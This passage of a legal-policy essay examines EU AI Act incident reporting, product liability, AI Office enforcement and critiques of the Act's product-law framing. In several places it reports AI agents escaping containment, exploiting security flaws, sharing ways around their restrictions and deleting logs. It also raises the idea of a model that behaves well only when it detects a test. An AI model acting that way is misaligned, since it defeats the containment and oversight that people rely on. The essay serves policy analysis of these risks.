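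Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch take the opposite view of Hugging Face. They argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Code of Practice helps to explain how both could be true, because its Measure 9.3 includes a category that Article 3(49) lacks. The measure sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

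| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must also report if it suspects a reasonable likelihood that its model was involved in causing the harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

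Hugging Face fits the five-day category easily. RubyGems fits only if the researchers are right that the agents tried to exploit security flaws, and if a regulator considers the result a serious breach. The German website fits least well. Anyone may edit it, so the agents did not need to break in, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds no obvious harm of the kind listed in Article 3(49). Yet thousands of agents were using the site to share ways around their restrictions, which is clearly relevant to whether a company can control its models. An agent that escapes, reads public web pages and stops could also reveal a serious weakness without triggering a report.

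The five-day category also has a weak legal basis. A provider that has not signed the voluntary Code could insist on the narrower list in the Act. The Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta stress that this guidance is not binding either. The Commission's November 2025 reporting template follows the Code.

Providers may still have reasons to report doubtful cases. Hennis notes that, under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes filing one less risky. He also notes that the Code mentions near misses in three places, although the Act never does. For example, if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the provider must reassess its Safety and Security Framework, but it does not have to report each near miss to the AI Office.

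GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and explicitly include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, which EU law does not require. OpenAI voluntarily let outside organisations investigate the Hugging Face breach, but with a limited scope. California officials said the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold.

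### Liability for a product that gets out

When a product counts as released also matters under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, but a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service.

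Gori told Soares that a manufacturer could argue that its product left its control against the company's wishes. With AI, he said, this raises the question of whether it is enough for a company to say that it did not want the escape, or whether somebody should examine what it did to prevent it. If saying so is enough, a company with poor containment would be in the same position as one that had taken every precaution.

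The directive would be of little use to Hugging Face anyway, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. A company would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on negligence. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the AI Act negotiations. Their discussion comes amid renewed calls for liability rules.

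### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to a later article by Stan. A provider could challenge fines for the May and July incidents themselves, because the Act's provision on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026.

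The requests for information of 24 August went to more than 30 providers. According to Soares, they covered how companies secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the security questions included one about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

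The Commission sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted more detail, including whether the models had affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer matters most for the argument that the rules can be enforced once an escape affects the EU market.

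The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026, although some press reports call this an investigation. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. Such a case would concern the company's risk management, so the Commission might not have to prove that the escape itself was a serious incident.

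It is less clear what the AI Office could order a company to do. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures make sense only if the model is on the market. OpenAI had already deactivated its prototype in July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can always say it has shut down one model and moved to another. He would prefer regulators to check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and to clarify what they can require of companies, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

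Benifei believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. He also wants clearer rules and fines that deter violations. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams could observe tests as they happen. In 2026, the AI Office instead depended largely on what companies chose to disclose and what outside researchers found.

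## What do critics and defenders say about treating AI as a product?

The argument over escaped models is partly about when a product counts as released, and it arises only because the EU built the Act on product law. Scholars questioned that choice years before the escapes. In their working paper *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2022) called the draft a "legal medley" of product safety and fundamental rights. In the published article, Almada and Petit (2025) warn that the mixture can fail if it does not account for structural differences between the two traditions.

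The case rests on three familiar problems in regulating technology. The first is the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that EU lawmakers ran into this problem when language models threatened to escape rules that depend on a specific use. The second is the "regulatory lens", the way a body of law shapes which problems regulators notice. The working paper lists "a mismatch between means and ends" instead. The third is path dependence, the tendency of institutions to carry on as before, so a lift inspector who takes on AI will probably look for the kind of defect that lifts have.

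### Rights and acceptable harm

Product law tolerates some harm. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, point out that product law relies on recalls, which happen after a product is in use. In EU fundamental rights law, by contrast, the test is usually whether someone violated a right, not how much measurable harm followed.

Suppose the hiring software from earlier wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in 500 because of a career break for childcare. An engineer would consider whether that error rate is low enough and what it would cost to lower it. If the rejected applicant sued for discrimination, the court would ask whether the employer treated her unlawfully, and the employer could not defend itself by showing that the software had treated the other 499 fairly.

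In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, an article on Oxford's law blog, Gauci finds the same gap in the Act's procedures. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation to assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the risk is still high after precautions, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment doesn't require the deployer to consult an authority first, only to file a summary. Gauci thinks the Act most resembles anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks assess their own risks and keep records for supervisors. Environmental law, by contrast, requires an assessment before the authorities give consent, and the public takes part.

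Gasiola and colleagues give the best reply. They would grade the severity of an interference with a right on a scale like the one EU court rulings already produce. Courts assess how serious an interference is to decide whether it is proportionate. Occasionally they assign it a monetary value, as when one court ordered the Commission to pay €400 over an unlawful transfer of a person's data to a non-EU country. Where money makes no sense, rulings still produce a ranking, because each time a court prefers data protection to the freedom to conduct a business, it shows which interference it considers worse.

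They also find this balancing in the Act's prohibitions. Employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. With some exceptions, police may not use live facial recognition in public places, even when harm is unlikely. *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* goes further in defending the Act and argues that fundamental rights work as legal thresholds in it.

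This answers the claim that rights and risk cannot be combined, but it leaves open who should combine them. A court weighs rights in public and lets the injured person respond, whereas under Article 9 a provider weighs them in its own files. Gasiola and colleagues themselves fear "risk hacking" at this stage.

### An object or a way of making decisions

Kaminski and Selbst's main complaint is that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or toys "rather than bureaucratic systems for decision-making". A job applicant's outcome depends on the software's ranking, but also on whether the recruiter has time to question it and whether the employer listens to complaints. The provider's conformity assessment covers the software and its instructions, but it cannot show how a particular personnel department will behave.

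Because the Act treats AI as a product, product regulators will do much of the enforcing, although member states have chosen different kinds of agencies. According to the plans that Kaminski and Selbst cite, Finland would rely on existing market surveillance authorities, with its transport and communications agency as the contact point. Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency, while Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities. A complaint about biased software may therefore go to a rights specialist in one country and a product inspector in another.

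Another consequence is that individuals have few ways to bring a case. Under the GDPR, a person can complain to the data protection authority and sue it if the answer is unsatisfactory. The national court can then refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, and such referrals have made that court a strong defender of privacy. The AI Act creates no comparable right to sue a provider or a regulator. Article 86 does give people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. A court in Sofia has already sent the Court of Justice a long list of questions about that article, in a dispute over automatically generated mobile phone bills.

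Kaminski and Selbst themselves supply much of the defence, arguing that the Act can concentrate on products because the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (for online platforms) and the Charter of Fundamental Rights protect people. The rejected applicant could use data protection and discrimination law against the employer. Kaminski and Selbst overstate one gap when they write that the EU has no harmonised product liability law. The Product Liability Directive is such a law, but it compensates for harms such as injury and property damage, so it would do little for someone who lost a job opportunity.

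The strength of this defence depends on whether she can prove what happened. The Act requires providers to keep detailed technical files, which would help her, but it gives the right to demand them to authorities, not to her.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer material inside. Violations can bring large fines, but the Act requires, for example, that training data be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are working out what such phrases mean. Companies that follow the resulting standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so most companies will probably treat the standards as the law. Kaminski and Selbst find it "downright bizarre" to leave decisions about fundamental rights to such organisations. They also cite Veale and Zuiderveen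 Borgesius, who think this puts a "constitutional bomb" under a system that has worked well for ordinary products.

EU law governs how the standards bodies work, however, so they are less private than they sound. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required disclosing the ones at issue. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if a standard does too little to protect fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Commission will protect those rights as strongly as a court would. The Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements that the Commission negotiated for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

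Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that providers of general-purpose models set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, thinks this follows from the concept of systemic risk. In finance, the term means that one institution's failure can bring down others, as in the 2008 crisis. General-purpose AI has no comparable record. Carey argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for not knowing what the models will do, and then leaves companies to decide what the term means.

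Carey also sees a gap in oversight between models and the systems that companies build from them. The systemic-risk duties apply to the model, but people come to harm through systems, which escape close oversight unless they are classed as high-risk. The travel-booking agent described earlier falls into this gap. Carey still wants general-purpose AI regulated and objects only to the legal category.

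Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that neither the Act nor comparable frameworks elsewhere define "acceptable risk" numerically. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set a maximum failure probability for an AI system and define the conditions in which that limit must hold. A statistical test would then check whether the system stays below the limit.

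The test takes an input, such as a road image for an automatic brake, and makes many copies with small random changes. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. It then uses the spread of these scores to estimate how often such changes would cause an error. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates came within 1 per cent of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. However, the method assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which is not always true.

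Even a precise probability can mislead, because it depends on what someone chooses to count. Gasiola and colleagues distinguish the chance that one use of a system causes harm from the chance that it harms anyone in a year. If hiring software wrongs one applicant in 10,000 at random and ranks 50,000 a year, the chance that it wrongs at least one of them is over 99 per cent. They add that a company could collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero.

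Teichmann looks for the missing content in older safety law, which often requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". This generally means adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. The test is hard to apply in full to loss of control, because nobody can estimate a precaution's benefit well. But a regulator can still use it to ask whether a company skipped a cheap and obvious precaution, such as closing a known route to the internet before testing a model's hacking skills.

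### Loss of control against fundamental rights

A separate dispute about the Code of Practice was over which risks should come first. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the drafters that their first list was "overly focused" on severe risks with little evidence behind them. It wanted them to prioritise "more immediate and evidenced risks to fundamental rights".

The third draft instead moved discrimination to an optional list and kept loss of control compulsory. In Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) write that the drafters apparently did this because they did not consider human rights risks to be among the main ones that stem from a model's "high-impact capabilities". Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* adds that, because developers cannot know every use of their model, the drafters thought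 companies building applications should answer for uses that infringe rights.

Critics disputed both reasons. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) notes that the Act's recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) connects rights risks to how developers train and fine-tune a model, which a company further down the chain may be unable to change. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), from negotiators of the Act, objects that the draft confused the capabilities that bring a model under the rules with the risks the model then presents.

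The Act gave the Code's drafters some support for leaving discrimination out of the compulsory risks. It defines a systemic risk as "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a cheap, old CV sorter can discriminate too. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, accept that large-scale discrimination may fall outside this definition, and they fault the Act for this. They would also count as systemic risks the harms that arise when many models fail together or institutions come to depend on AI. But they say large-scale manipulation may fall outside the definition too, and the Code kept that as a compulsory risk. If the strict reading excludes discrimination, the drafters should have explained why it does not exclude manipulation.

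The final text made some concessions to critics. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, calls the result a significant step. Concern about loss of control therefore did not push rights out of the Code entirely, although the treatment of rights risks still depends on the provider's own analysis.

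According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, industry groups mostly found the Code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Meta argued that the Code goes beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the rest, so loss of control was not necessarily what companies minded most. On the advocates' side, Kaminski and Selbst relay a report that model companies had privileged access to the latest drafts.

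The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs defend it in the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They call it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They also ask the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, which supports the narrow list. They do not discuss fundamental rights.

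Some defenders of the Code concede to critics who find it weak that it is only part of what is needed. They ask for regular updates, a channel for whistleblowers and 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

### Does it matter why a model does harm?

Most of these objections apply to a simple CV sorter as much as to an agent with goals of its own. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) comes closer to the problem of goals by criticising the habit of equating safety with reliability. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A system can be dangerous even when its parts are reliable, as when people with bad intentions use accurate facial recognition to target a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying can still be safe because pilots train for sudden changes and get fresh measurements in flight.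 Dobbe concludes that product standards "will never be sufficient", because they focus on technical measures and safety also depends on people and organisations.

The bad intentions in the facial recognition example are human, but the same reasoning applies to a model that competently pursues a goal nobody gave it. Levy and Perl's certificate, for instance, treats failures as random and excludes attacks by outsiders. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its misbehavior is neither random nor an outside attack, and the model could receive an excellent certificate.

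The opposing argument is that courts and regulators can act without knowing why a model did harm. A court can compensate someone burned by a kettle, and an authority can recall the kettle, without knowing why it failed. Much of AI regulation can work the same way. The AI Office does not need to know why an agent deletes logs to demand that its provider stop it. Dobbe's pilots suggest how prevention might also work without that knowledge, by building the surrounding system so that a bad output does no damage.

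The argument is weaker for prevention than for compensation, because the cause affects which precautions will work. More training on difficult commands might fix a misunderstanding, but it could also make an agent with an unwanted goal better at reaching it. Barriers such as sandboxes and off switches help in both cases, but they have to be stronger in the second because the agent may look for ways around them.
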